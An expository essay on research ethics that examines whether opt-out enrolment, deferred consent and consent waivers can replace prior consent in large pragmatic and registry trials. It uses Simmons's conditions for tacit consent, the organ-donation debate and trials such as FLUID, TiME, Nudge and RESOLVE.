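# Opt-out and deferred consent as substitutes for prior consent in large trials

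## Prior consent in trials and the procedures that replace it

Prior consent is the informed agreement a person gives before researchers enrol them in a study. Medical trials usually require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that the Nuremberg Code, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Most trials still start with an information sheet and a signature.

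Some large trials enrol people without their prior consent. In opt-out enrolment, researchers tell people about a trial and include everyone who does not object. In deferred consent, they enrol people first and afterwards ask permission to continue and to use the data they already hold. An ethics committee has to agree beforehand, and its permission to enrol people without asking them is called a waiver of consent. Ethicists and trial investigators disagree about how far these procedures can replace prior consent.

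### One patient, five procedures

A woman is going into hospital for a major operation and will need fluid through a drip. Hospitals commonly use either saline (salt water) or a balanced solution, whose mix of salts is closer to that of blood. Doctors had used both for decades when investigators set out to compare them. In a trial, she would be assigned one of the two at random. The consent procedure determines when she is told this, whether her silence counts as consent, and what would stop if she refused.

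| Procedure | When she learns of the trial | What her silence means | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Before the drip goes in | No; she stays out | The assigned fluid and the study's use of her data |
| Opt-out enrolment | Before, by letter, leaflet or a short conversation | Yes; she is in | The fluid, the use of her data, or both, depending on the trial |
| Deferred consent | After the drip has started | Nothing at first, since nobody has asked; trials differ on an unanswered request later | Further participation and sometimes the use of her data, never the fluid she has already had |
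| Notification alone | Before, during or after, often from a poster | Nothing; her answer changes nothing | Nothing |
| Full waiver | Perhaps never | Nothing; she does not know there is a question | Nothing; she has no occasion to refuse |

Investigators have run the fluid comparison under three of these procedures. *The effects of 0.9% saline versus Plasma-Lyte 148 on renal function* reports that an Australian hospital enrolled surgical patients by opt-out because both fluids were common treatments and taking part added minimal risk at most. In South Korea, doctors compared similar fluids in people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. *Saline versus Plasma Solution-A in Initial Resuscitation of Patients* describes how they gave the assigned fluid without consent, because they could not ask anyone before starting the drip, and approached a surrogate as soon as possible once the heart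 was beating again. In the FLUID trial in Ontario, whole hospitals were stocked with mainly one fluid at a time under a full waiver of consent. Its protocol, *A Hospital-Wide Open-Label Cluster Crossover Pragmatic Comparative Effectiveness Randomized Trial*, justifies the waiver on the grounds that the risk was minimal and the study could not go ahead if staff had to ask for consent.

A patient can refuse a trial through exit from exposure, which keeps the intervention away from her, or exit from data use, which keeps her records out of the study. A patient who objected to FLUID could have had at most the second, because her ward would have had little of the other fluid. In *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024) describe SUNSET-ICU, where no one could exit from exposure. The trial randomly assigned blocks of seven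 nights to have either an intensive care specialist in the hospital overnight or only doctors in training. Staff could tell a patient about this, but they could not change the night staffing for her. By contrast, in STOP CRC, an American bowel cancer screening trial that O'Rourke uses as an example in *Mechanisms for Notification*, clinics wrote ahead to patients who were overdue for a test, and anyone who rang to decline could stop the kit from coming.

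People can also object before any trial is proposed (advance refusal) or leave a trial after joining (withdrawal). Opt-out of contact is a form of prior consent, despite its similar name to opt-out enrolment. Researchers approach everyone who has not objected to being approached, but each person must still agree before joining.

Published papers use "opt-out consent" and "waiver" inconsistently. The Australian fluid team wrote that its committee approved opt-out consent, but also that the committee waived consent. Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research*, use "waiver" only for trials whose investigators need not inform people or ask for their consent. Watson, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Does Waiver of Informed Consent in Low-Risk Randomised Controlled Trials Improve Research*, also count opt-out trials as waivers. A published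 total of waivers may therefore include both people who received a letter about the trial and people who never heard of it.

Trials that inform participants vary greatly in how much they tell them. O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, argue that investigators with a waiver should still inform participants unless they can justify not doing so. One of their examples is ACP-PEACE, a trial about helping older patients plan their future care. Its investigators put up posters saying that research used anonymous health records and giving a telephone number for questions or opting out, but the posters named no study. In TiME, a trial of longer dialysis sessions, each eligible patient got a document explaining the purpose, the procedures and how to opt out. Both trials offered an opt-out, but patients could hardly have used the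 one in ACP-PEACE to refuse that trial specifically, because the posters didn't mention it.

### Why investigators avoid asking first

The fluid comparison is a pragmatic trial, which compares treatments under ordinary care conditions. The term goes back to Schwartz and Lellouch, who in 1967 contrasted pragmatic trials with explanatory trials, which are tightly controlled tests of how a treatment works in the body. Mehl, Morain and Sugarman point out in *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* (2025) that most trials lie somewhere between the two.

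Many pragmatic trials are also registry trials, which find or follow their participants through an existing patient register. *Registry-based randomised controlled trials* (Shiely, O Shea and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 registry trials with between 209 and 106,000 participants each. It lists quicker recruitment, lower cost and more complete outcome data among the advantages, and the timing of consent among the difficulties.

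Investigators give several reasons for not seeking prior consent. One is that too few people may join. Watson and colleagues estimate that perhaps 5–15% of the people approached for a very large screening trial would agree to take part. Another is cost. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains that recruiting patients individually in every part of every FLUID hospital would have been very expensive, when routine records already held the outcomes. In some trials, asking for consent would also interfere with the experiment. For example, discussing a study of screening reminders with people would in effect remind them about screening.

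Requiring written consent can also make a trial's sample less representative. Siriwardana and colleagues note that people who complete the process tend to be younger, with fewer other illnesses and a better prognosis, partly because the forms use technical and legal language. Watson and colleagues add that low income, inflexible jobs and caring duties also keep people out. A trial without these people may produce results that are wrong for them. Siriwardana and colleagues say that strict eligibility rules also produce unrepresentative samples. Dropping prior consent does not fix that. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge that the people excluded by a consent form are likely to be the same people who do not read an opt-out letter or ring the number to opt out, so an opt-out procedure includes them largely because they did not respond.

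Some investigators also make a moral case. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent*, which draws on a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health, starts from the fact that patients already get whichever treatment their doctor or hospital favours, and that some are harmed by the worse one without anybody noticing. A trial uses that arbitrary variation to learn which treatment is better. The argument is strong where the choice is arbitrary, as it mostly is with the brand of fluid a hospital stocks, but weaker where a doctor would have chosen one treatment for a particular patient. O'Rourke and colleagues report an ongoing dispute over whether replacing clinical judgement with chance adds risk.

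None of these reasons alone is enough for a committee. Siriwardana and colleagues compared 14 sets of international and national guidelines, and all of them allow a waiver only if the research would otherwise be impracticable and carries no more than minimal risk. Inconvenience alone does not count as impracticable, but the boundary is unclear, since draft British guidance accepts "a disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources".

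The Swedish TASTE trial shows that a fast, cheap trial can still ask patients for consent first, at least briefly. It tested whether sucking out the clot before opening a blocked heart artery saved lives. Doctors randomised 7,244 patients within a national heart register in under three years, found no effect on deaths, and largely gave up the practice. According to *Nothing to lose and the possibility of gaining*, the trial enrolled 60% of all patients referred for the procedure in Sweden and Iceland and cost over 90% less than a conventional trial. Most of the saving came from using existing records. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) explains that the register enrols patients by opt-out, but that doctors asked each trial patient for verbal consent before the procedure and a signature within 24 hours. However, verbal consent given during a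 heart attack may not mean very much.

### What consent does

Consent gives researchers authorisation to do something they would otherwise have no right to do to a person's body or private life. Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017), in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, distinguish this from control, which is merely the power to decide whether enrolment happens. Authorisation requires a competent person who agrees voluntarily and has had a fair chance to understand. Control requires far less, since a frightened or confused patient can keep herself out of a trial by shaking her head, without anyone testing her understanding first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about treatment, where refusing an intervention in the body often binds doctors even if the patient could not have given valid consent to it.

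Much of the argument over opt-out enrolment is about that difference. Dickert and colleagues apply it to HEAT-PPCI, a British trial of two standard anti-clotting drugs that used deferred consent. Patients were randomised within minutes of arriving with a heart attack. The investigators doubted that anyone in that state could make an informed choice, and Dickert and colleagues agree, but they still think staff could have mentioned the trial and let patients decline. A few sentences would have given patients control and spared them from finding out later that they had been enrolled. It would not have given the investigators authorisation or shown that the trial suited a patient's values. Dickert and colleagues accept that limitation for two approved drugs with similar risks, but would not accept it for a choice between surgery and tablets.

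Consent also lets people protect their own interests. A committee judges risk for the typical participant and cannot know everyone's history. In an example from Dickert and colleagues, a person who hears beforehand that an interview study will ask about past drug use may realise that answering would be traumatic. Similarly, a patient who reads a list of reasons not to take a drug may recognise that one applies to her.

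The third function is to let researchers learn, when many people refuse, that something about the study is unacceptable. Largent and colleagues worry that a waiver removes this signal, as may have happened in TiME. The trial randomly assigned dialysis centres either to sessions of at least 4.25 hours for new patients or to usual care, where sessions had averaged about 3.5 hours. It ran under a waiver, with the written notice described above, and stopped early because too few patients had the longer sessions. The team attributed this mainly to patients' reluctance to stay in the chair longer than others at the same centre, and later thought that more consultation beforehand might have led to a better design. Consent interviews would probably have revealed this reluctance sooner.

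Dickert and colleagues identify seven functions of consent, including openness about what is happening, public trust and the integrity of researchers. A good notice can serve several of these without anyone's agreement.

### How often trials skip prior consent

In *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, Zhang, Nicholls and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reports of 1,988 pragmatic trials published between January 2014 and April 2019. Investigators reported consent in 85.0% of the trials, a waiver or no consent in 7.0%, and consent for one part, such as data collection, with a waiver for another in 1.3%. The other 6.6% of reports did not mention consent.

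The survey also found that 2.9% of trials, or 53, used an alternative to the standard written form. Of these, 37 had moved the consent process onto a tablet or a website and only 14 used a simple opt-out, so the 2.9% is not the share of opt-out trials. Zhang and colleagues did not look for deferred consent, so the survey cannot show how common it was.

The odds of skipping consent were about twice as high in trials that began after 2013 as in those that began before 2010. Of the 165 trials with a waiver for at least one part, only 76 gave any justification. Of these, 22 cited minimal risk and another 22 said the treatments were standard care, which international guidelines do not accept as grounds for a waiver.

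Most of those trials began before ethicists had proposed the newer consent models. *Systematic review of approaches to informed consent in recent high-impact clinical trials*, by Demasi, Muhs and colleagues, covers trials from May 2023 to April 2024 in the two leading American medical journals. Of 149 trials with at least one American site, 15 went ahead without prior written consent. That proportion, about one in ten, is close to the older figure, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend. Although these trials were a minority, they held 93.1% of all the participants, nearly 2.8 million, and one very large trial accounted for over half of the people enrolled under waivers. Only nine of the 15 discussed telling patients.

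### Judging respect for autonomy

Whether such a trial respects people's autonomy, their authority over their own lives, depends partly on facts. One is awareness, meaning whether the person knows about the trial while knowing could still change something. A notice does not guarantee awareness. In a national American survey experiment by Weinfurt and colleagues, described by Mehl and colleagues, some people read about a study that would use general notification with an opt-out. Between 21% and 36% of them did not realise that they would be enrolled by default. The study they read about was imaginary, which is typical of this literature. Of the 82 publications that Mehl and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on hypothetical scenarios and seven were part of a running trial.

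Understanding goes further than awareness and covers what the trial compares, that allocation is random, and what will happen if the person does nothing. The fair standard is prior consent as people actually experience it, and Dickert and colleagues cite several studies in which participants who had signed a form did not grasp randomisation. Ease of refusal depends on how much effort and awkwardness saying no involves. It is much easier to say "I'd rather not" to a nurse who has just asked than to find a poster, write down a number and ring it during office hours.

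The match between enrolment and preference is the extent to which the people in a trial are those who would have wanted to be there. A procedure can fail by including people who would have refused, as opt-out enrolment is prone to do, or by leaving out people who would have joined, as prior consent is prone to do. Low opt-out rates are not enough to show a good match without the other measures. In the Yorkshire Lung Screening Study, which randomised 89,917 people, Watson and colleagues report that 0.14% had registered an objection, either to the study or through the health service's general opt-out from data use. They take this as a sign that most patients did not actively oppose the model, but warn that it depends on whether patients understood the opt-out and could reach it. The trial fully explained the research only to people who were offered a lung check and attended it, so for most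 of the rest, the lack of an objection is weak evidence of what they wanted.

Researchers measure later approval by asking people after the fact whether they minded being enrolled. It is the easiest result to collect after deferred consent, but also the weakest. People answer knowing how their treatment turned out, sometimes while the same staff are still caring for them, and the figures omit those who died or never replied. More fundamentally, being glad afterwards is different from having agreed. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if nearly everyone in her position is later grateful for the operation. Disapproval is more informative than approval, because a patient who says she would have refused has identified an enrolment that went against her wishes, while "I don't mind" may mean only that things turned out all right.

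## When silence can count as consent

Under opt-out enrolment, anyone who does nothing becomes a participant. People defend this in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some treat the patient's silence as an act of consent (tacit consent). Others take it as a sign that she would have agreed if asked (presumed consent). Still others think that researchers don't need her consent, usually because the risk is minimal. The Australian fluid team's mixed wording suggests that the team relied both on patients' silence and on the view that it didn't need their consent.

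Each defence needs different support. Tacit consent depends on whether the patient knew what her silence would mean. For presumed consent, a good survey of what patients want might be enough, even if she never got a letter about the trial. If the defence is that consent is unnecessary, her silence doesn't matter.

### Simmons's conditions

Philosophers worked out the conditions for tacit consent while arguing about government. John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. The political philosopher A. John Simmons rejected this in *Tacit consent and political obligation* (1976) and again in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), but he thought real tacit consent was fairly common outside politics.

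Simmons gives the example of a company board. The chairman announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, says that everyone must attend, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. According to Simmons, the members have now consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", so the chairman has a right to move the meeting and they have a duty to attend. The word "tacit" describes only how they consented.

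Silence has this effect only under five conditions:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for the person's consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. The person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

Conditions 1 to 3 exclude silence that comes from confusion. A board would violate condition 4 if members had to do a back handspring to object, and condition 5 if the chairman had objectors sacked and jailed. Mild discomfort does not invalidate consent, so a member who is nervous of the chairman, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, still consents by keeping quiet. This standard may be too lenient for hospitals, where a patient who finds it awkward to refuse a nurse may also need that nurse's help during the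 night.

Simmons treats consent as an act rather than an attitude. A member who hears the question about moving the meeting to Tuesday and says nothing has consented, even if he privately hates the change. Someone who would have welcomed the change but left the room before the announcement has not consented to it.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, challenges the requirement of awareness. He imagines a board member who daydreams through a clear announcement. Edward argues that the others could reasonably tell him afterwards that he had consented, because it was his own fault that he missed it. He adds that people who join a board may thereby accept a rule that silence counts as consent. That rule makes the example convincing, but hospital patients, who came for an operation, have accepted nothing like it. One might still blame a patient for ignoring a clear letter, but hardly for missing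 a poster.

### Hume's ship

In *Of the Original Contract*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by living in its country. He asks whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can freely choose to leave. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Nobody would conclude from the man's staying on board that he accepts the captain's authority.

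In this example, condition 5 is not met. Once awake, the man may understand his situation, and climbing over the rail may be easy, but it would kill him. Simmons uses the ship to discuss conditions 4 and 5 together, since emigrating is hard and also means giving up a lot. It also matters that the man was asleep when he came aboard, because he never chose to board and so never accepted the risk of being stuck there.

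Hume also has an argument that bears on condition 1. People born under a government generally believe they owe it allegiance by birth. Someone who thinks a matter is not up to him can't be making a choice about it by staying. Hume's best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

Both arguments apply to hospitals. When a trial assigns one treatment to a whole hospital, as FLUID did, a patient who objects could in theory go elsewhere. For a woman about to have major surgery, leaving would be like jumping off Hume's ship, though less deadly. This objection does not apply to FLUID, which had a waiver, but it would defeat any claim that patients consented by staying. Hume's point about choice applies to patients who assume that hospitals do whatever research they like. They may read a notice as information and not realise that it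 offers them a choice.

Researchers can often give people a less harmful way to refuse than a state can. Simmons considers a government that pays for the poor to emigrate, and doubts that even this would satisfy condition 5, that dissent must not be extremely detrimental to the person dissenting, because people would still lose their homes, families and friends. In a trial comparing two fluids, a hospital using one can keep some of the other for patients who opt out.

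### The dispute over organ donation

In countries with opt-out organ donation, such as Austria and Spain, the law lets doctors take organs from dead people who never registered an objection. Three philosophers disagree about whether this respects autonomy, and some of their premises apply to trials more than others.

Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, thinks that silence can count as consent to donation even when nobody has actually consented. He distinguishes two models, in a passage quoted by MacKay in *Opt-out and consent*. On a non-interference model, nobody may interfere with a person's body without explicit permission. On a respect-for-wishes model, others should treat the body as the person wanted. Gill argues that non-interference cannot guide doctors once a patient is brain-dead, because they have to do something with the body whether or not the patient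 left instructions. They should therefore follow the patient's wishes as best they can. They might mistakenly take organs from someone who objected, or fail to take them from someone who wanted to donate, and Gill considers these mistakes equally bad. Because most people want to donate, an opt-out system leads to fewer mistakes. Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, calls this the Fewer Mistakes Argument.

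Gill's argument for opting out depends on treating the two kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 people want to donate their organs and 30 do not, and that half of each group would get round to filling in a form. Then 35 willing donors would never register under an opt-in system, while 15 unwilling people would never object under an opt-out system. Opting out produces fewer errors, so Gill's argument favours it. But if taking organs against someone's wishes is three times as bad as failing to take them from a willing donor, the 15 errors count as 45, which is worse than the 35 under opting in.

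MacKay objects that the state, unlike a doctor guessing what a brain-dead patient wanted, can ask people for their decision, because a donor register records the choices of people who are alive and competent. He argues that respect for autonomy requires asking in advance when the decision may really arise, people are likely to care about it, and asking is not unreasonably burdensome. For example, if a patient might need a blood transfusion during an operation, the surgeon should find out whether she is a Jehovah's Witness before she is unconscious. MacKay doesn't conclude that opt-out donation is wrong, since its benefits might outweigh this failure to respect autonomy.

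Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, defends opt-out organ donation on the ground that people who do not opt out really have consented. He agrees with critics that consent is an act and so cannot be presumed, but he argues that silence can be that act. Saunders (2016), in *Understanding (and) consent*, explains that there is no "natural" act of consent, so a state can decide whether people consent by carrying a donor card or by not registering an objection. MacKay reports that silence counts as consent only if the state has clearly communicated what it will mean and opting out is not unreasonably burdensome.

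MacKay accepts that silence can be valid consent, but only from people who understand that it will count as consent. Clear communication does not guarantee that understanding. He imagines Peter, an Austrian who saw some government advertisements about organ donation but paid too little attention and never realised that he was on the register. Many real people are probably like Peter. In a European survey MacKay cites, only 28% of people knew their country's rules on donation and transplantation, with 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain. Saunders had already answered that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay replies that this principle is relevant to whether Peter's doctors broke the law, but not to whether he authorised them to take his organs.

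In *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, Saunders (2023) rejects the claim that there is no consent of any kind without understanding, and questions the weaker claim that valid consent requires understanding. He concedes that consent may be uninformed where a state has not educated the public, but points out that active consent can be just as uninformed, as when people tick a box about website cookies without reading anything. He suggests that states with opt-out systems write to every individual.

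MacKay has the stronger argument about Peter. Simmons's condition 1 requires, with good reason, that the person be aware that consent is at issue. Part of the appeal of consent, as Simmons argues about government, is that it stops others from binding people without their knowledge. If Peter can consent without knowing that there was a question, consent no longer protects him in this way. It is less obvious that he must also have understood the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a patient who neglects to follow a simple explanation that she could easily have understood. Some philosophers think that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. That seems reasonable for someone who knows that she has a decision to make, but Peter did not know that he had one.

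### Living patients

Gill's argument gives almost no support to opt-out trials in competent patients, because he holds that doctors should treat them according to the non-interference model. An investigator might try to extend the argument to the woman waiting for her operation. She must have some fluid in her drip, and in ordinary care nobody asks her which, so perhaps doctors should do what patients like her would probably want. But Gill relied on patients' wishes because a brain-dead patient can no longer give permission, and this woman still can.

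The two errors are also harder to treat as equal in a trial. If researchers leave out someone who would have joined, she gets ordinary care and misses a chance to help others. If they include someone who would have refused, they assign part of her treatment at random against her will. The difference between these errors is small when the trial compares two common fluids, but it grows as the treatments become less alike.

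MacKay's argument carries over to trials more easily, except that investigators often deny that asking for consent is practical. Whether it is practical depends on the trial. A patient with a planned operation will talk to several members of staff beforehand, and one of them could mention the fluids. Asking everyone who passes through a dozen hospitals is much harder. MacKay does not specify how much of a burden is unreasonable.

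In some ways a trial can meet Simmons's conditions more easily than a national donor register. Researchers can write to a named person about one event in the near future, while governments rely on advertising about something most people would rather not think about. But people can opt out of donation at any time in their adult lives, and may have only a few days to opt out of a trial. Patients may also worry that refusing will affect their care, a concern that doesn't arise with donation after death.

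### A letter, a poster and a language barrier

Suppose the fluid trial uses opt-out enrolment and the hospital tries three kinds of notice. The first is a letter that arrives three weeks before the operation. It describes the two fluids and explains that the patient will be in the trial unless she returns a prepaid slip by a certain date, and that refusing will not affect her care. The second is a poster in the clinic that briefly describes the trial and gives a telephone number for people who do not want to take part. The third is the same letter, sent to a patient who cannot read the language it is written in.

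| Simmons's condition | Letter with reply slip | Clinic poster | Letter she cannot read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware that her consent is at issue | Yes, if she reads it | Only if she notices it and sees that it applies to her | No |
| Has time to object and knows how | Yes | Possibly, if she writes down the number | She has time but does not know how |
| Knows the deadline | Yes | No | No |
| Can object easily | Yes | Fairly easily, in office hours | Only with a translator |
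| Does not suffer badly for objecting | Yes | Probably, but she has no assurance of it | Yes, but she cannot know this |

Patients can give real tacit consent by not replying to the letter, but the hospital cannot distinguish a patient who read it and was content from one who threw it away unopened. Simmons allows an exception to his conditions when people confirm that they meant their silence as consent, so a nurse could ask at admission whether the patient saw the letter and is happy to take part. This would remove the doubt, but it would also turn the procedure into a brief form of prior consent and use up some of the time that opt-out enrolment was supposed to save.

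Hardly anyone consents to a trial by walking past a poster about it. If the hospital added a deadline for objecting and let people object at the reception desk, silence might count as consent from patients who had read the poster, but not from any who hadn't.

Even with the careful design, the silence of a patient who can't read the letter is no more a sign of consent than if the letter had been lost in the post. Edward's test of responsibility gives the same result, especially if her records show that she needs an interpreter. People also sign forms they don't understand, as Saunders says, but if staff had to get an answer from her before enrolling her, they would probably discover the problem and wait until they found an interpreter. Under opt-out enrolment, she is enrolled because she didn't understand the letter. Leaving such patients out makes the sample less representative, but a hospital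 can avoid that by translating the letter.

### Silence as evidence

Simmons distinguishes a sign of consent from behaviour that only "implies" consent, for instance by suggesting that the person would have said yes if asked. Researchers who cannot show that patients consented may hope that silence reveals what they would have chosen. Knowing this may be useful, but it does not give anyone a right to act.

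Silence is better evidence of consent when more of the unwilling people manage to object. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 patients in every 100 would refuse a trial if asked. If only 15% of those 20 notice the poster and ring the number, three people opt out. The other 97 include 17 who did not want to take part, or about 18%, which is close to the original 20%. The researchers have learned almost nothing from the 3% opt-out rate, though it looks like overwhelming support. If a good letter enabled 90% of the unwilling patients to object, 18 would opt out, and only two of the remaining 82 would be unwilling. A higher opt-out rate in a real trial can therefore mean that the procedure is working better.

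Defaults also weaken silence as evidence of consent. MacKay and Robinson (2016), in *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies*, argue that opt-out systems take advantage of people's cognitive biases and bypass their reasoning. Someone who stays in a trial because she put off filling in the opt-out slip has revealed little about her views on it.

Tacit consent depends less directly on evidence of what people approve of. Some of Saunders's critics thought that a consent procedure should track approval at least roughly. In *Opt-out donation and tacit consent*, Saunders (2012) replies that this is not obviously necessary. If consent is an act, he is right about each person who knowingly keeps silent, since she has consented whatever she feels. But a procedure that regularly enrols people who would have refused has probably left many of them unaware that they had a choice.

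*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which a person can rebut. In a trial, researchers could then count silence after a clear letter as consent, but if a patient said that she never received the letter, they would have to accept that she had not consented. This rule is practical, but it protects only patients who eventually find out that they were in a trial.

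### When consent is not needed

If a study does not need consent, researchers do not have to show that silence expresses it. They still have to defend the intervention itself, and low risk is only part of that defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two cancer checks that a doctor might make without consent. Examining a man's testicles would be a serious violation, while looking at a mole on his cheek from across the desk might not be a violation at all. Neither is likely to injure him, but they differ in how much they intrude on his body. By this reasoning, a study that only reads records has a better case for doing without consent than an equally safe study that changes what goes into a patient's vein. The committee's usual minimal-risk test does not fully capture that difference.

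Saunders (2010), in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, applies the political philosopher David Estlund's argument that if it would be wrong for someone to withhold consent, the lack of consent may not count against going ahead. This has some force for organ donation, because a dead person gives up very little and someone else may live. It is much harder to show that it would be wrong for a patient to decline to have her drip chosen at random, even in a good trial.

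Researchers can do without consent and still respect refusals. Saunders notes that some philosophers think doctors need no consent to take organs from the dead, but may not take them if the person objected. Many opt-out trials could take the same position. The researchers would rely on a waiver of consent for everyone who stays silent, and promise to leave out anyone who objects. They would still need notices that people see and can act on, but they would have no reason to say that silent patients had consented.

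## How opt-out enrolment has worked in pragmatic and registry trials

The Nudge study in Colorado tested whether text messages would get people with conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes to refill their prescriptions on time. The investigators wanted thousands of ordinary patients, so they enrolled everyone who did not object. Sandy, Glorioso and colleagues (2021), in *Leave me out*, describe the steps:

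1. Staff searched the electronic records of two Denver health systems for eligible patients. They left out anyone who spoke neither English nor Spanish.
2. They posted each patient a packet containing a letter from the local lead investigator, answers to common questions, an opt-out form, a short survey for people who opted out, and a stamped envelope. The packet was in the patient's recorded language, or in both languages if the record gave none.
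3. Patients had four weeks to return the form, which had the deadline printed on it. They could also ring or email with questions.
4. Staff enrolled everyone whose form had not arrived by the deadline. If a form came late, they removed the patient then.
5. If the post office returned a packet, staff left that patient out of the study.

For a patient who read the packet, this procedure meets nearly all the conditions for tacit consent. The last step kept the investigators from counting an undelivered letter as consent, but they could not tell whether patients whose letters were delivered had opened them.

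### Opting out when the whole clinic is randomised

Patients who opted out of the Nudge trial received no text messages, so they avoided the intervention itself. This is harder to arrange when investigators randomise whole clinics, as they often do in dialysis trials.

The TiME trial, which tested longer dialysis sessions, enrolled 7,035 patients at 266 centres with no research staff on site. The American Society of Nephrology (2019) presented this as proof that an opt-out approach could enrol large numbers efficiently. But the trial ended early, partly because patients were reluctant to stay for the longer sessions. Median follow-up was 1.1 years (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *TiME Trial Confirms Feasibility of Embedding Large Pragmatic Trials in Clinical Care*, 2019). Patients can be enrolled in an opt-out trial simply by ignoring a leaflet, so high enrolment does not show that they accept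 the treatment being tested.

RESOLVE, an international trial led from Australia, compares two sodium levels in dialysis fluid. It follows patients largely through existing registers. ANZDATA's *Randomised Evaluation of SOdium dialysate Levels on Vascular Events* states that the Australian and New Zealand dialysis registry supplies data on deaths, heart attacks and strokes. According to The George Institute's *Randomised Evaluation of Sodium Dialysate Levels on Vascular Events (RESOLVE)*, each dialysis unit consents to take part, and the investigators seek either a waiver or opt-out consent for its patients.

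The British arm uses opt-out consent, as NIHR's *UK-specific Implementation of the RESOLVE Protocol* specifies. The trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public register of clinical trials, describes the process. Posters and leaflets in the unit tell patients about the study and link to a website, and staff can supply a fuller information sheet. Patients can then opt out of data collection. Researchers collect baseline data from the unit's records on everyone who has not opted out. The unit learns which sodium level it must use only after this baseline collection, and then makes that level the default on its machines. Later data come from two routine sources, the UK Renal Registry and NHS Digital.

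Opting out of RESOLVE keeps a patient's records out of the study, but she still has her dialysis in a unit whose machines are set to the level the trial assigned. Units must use that level in at least 90% of sessions, which leaves some room for exceptions. A patient who objected to the fluid would presumably have to ask her doctor for a different prescription, as she could have done without a trial.

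REDUCCTION, a trial of measures to prevent infections from dialysis catheters, had the same limit. *Multifaceted intervention to reduce haemodialysis catheter related bloodstream infections* describes how 37 Australian kidney services switched to the new measures in stages, with every patient in a service getting the same care. Each service used either a waiver of consent or an opt-out from data collection, depending on local advice. Patients' rights over their records could therefore depend on where they lived. It would be hard to object to patients' exposure to the measures, though, since few people would want to refuse better infection control.

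When a trial randomises whole clinics or districts, people in them can sometimes still decline the intervention. *Involving users in the design of a randomised controlled trial*, about a planned breast-screening trial, contrasts interventions that staff offer to each person with those that reach everyone at once. A woman can decline an individual offer even though she could not decline randomisation, but she has no real way to opt out if a water company adds fluoride to the supply. The breast-screening researchers planned to let women opt out by post, by telephone, online or in person at their appointment.

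### Trials run through a register

In a registry trial, researchers may need permission to look at the register before they can find out who is eligible. This happened in DREAM, a trial in north-east England that added reminders for patients and advice for doctors to an existing diabetes register. Eccles, Whitty and colleagues (2007) report in *A pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial of a Diabetes REcall And Management system* that the trial randomised 58 general practices. In one health area, the ethics committee approved the trial on condition that individual patients of participating practices could opt out. The researchers had to write to patients before seeing their records, so they wrote to many more people than the trial could include.

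The order of those steps protects privacy better than the one in Nudge, where staff searched records first and wrote afterwards. It also means asking people to decide about a trial they may not be eligible for.

Other trials rely on a registry that has its own opt-out. *The Symptom Monitoring with Feedback Trial (SWIFT)* describes a trial of regular symptom questionnaires for dialysis patients. Staff invite everyone who attends a participating unit during a two-week period, give them an information sheet and record who declines. But anyone who has opted out of the ANZDATA registry cannot join, because the researchers would be unable to collect some of the outcomes. This excludes patients who left the registry over a general worry about privacy but might have wanted to join the trial.

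Australia's dementia register, which is meant to help recruit for trials but is not itself a trial, has a careful opt-out for some patients and none for others. *The protocol of a clinical quality registry for dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (Lin, Wallis and colleagues, 2020) describes the opt-out procedure. A doctor gives the patient a postcard about the register, the clinic enters her details in a holding database, and register staff then contact her to explain how to opt out. She has four weeks to do so by email, free telephone call or prepaid post, and can still leave later. If she lacks the capacity to decide, a person responsible for her can opt out on her behalf.

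The register includes other patients under a waiver, without contacting them or anyone close to them. Some of these patients could make the decision themselves, but their doctors have not told them their diagnosis. A letter from a dementia register would be a terrible way to find out. Yet under the waiver, a patient whose doctor has not told her about her illness also loses the chance to refuse the use of her data. Register staff do not hold contact details for these patients, though they keep names and other identifiers to link hospital and death records.

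### What the rules allow

Legal systems differ on whether silence counts as consent. In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal rules for research on people, has no category of opt-out consent, so investigators who want to enrol people by opt-out need a waiver. To qualify, the research must pose minimal risk, be impracticable without the waiver, and not harm participants' rights or welfare. Investigators should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. Since 2024 the Food and Drug Administration has allowed similar waivers in minimal-risk trials of the products it regulates.

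Article 30 of the European Union's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation goes further by letting a member state treat consent as given when a person has received the information before inclusion and does not object, whereas American law excuses researchers from needing consent. Article 30 applies only to trials that take place in a single country, randomise groups instead of individuals, and compare standard treatments with authorised medicines at little added risk.

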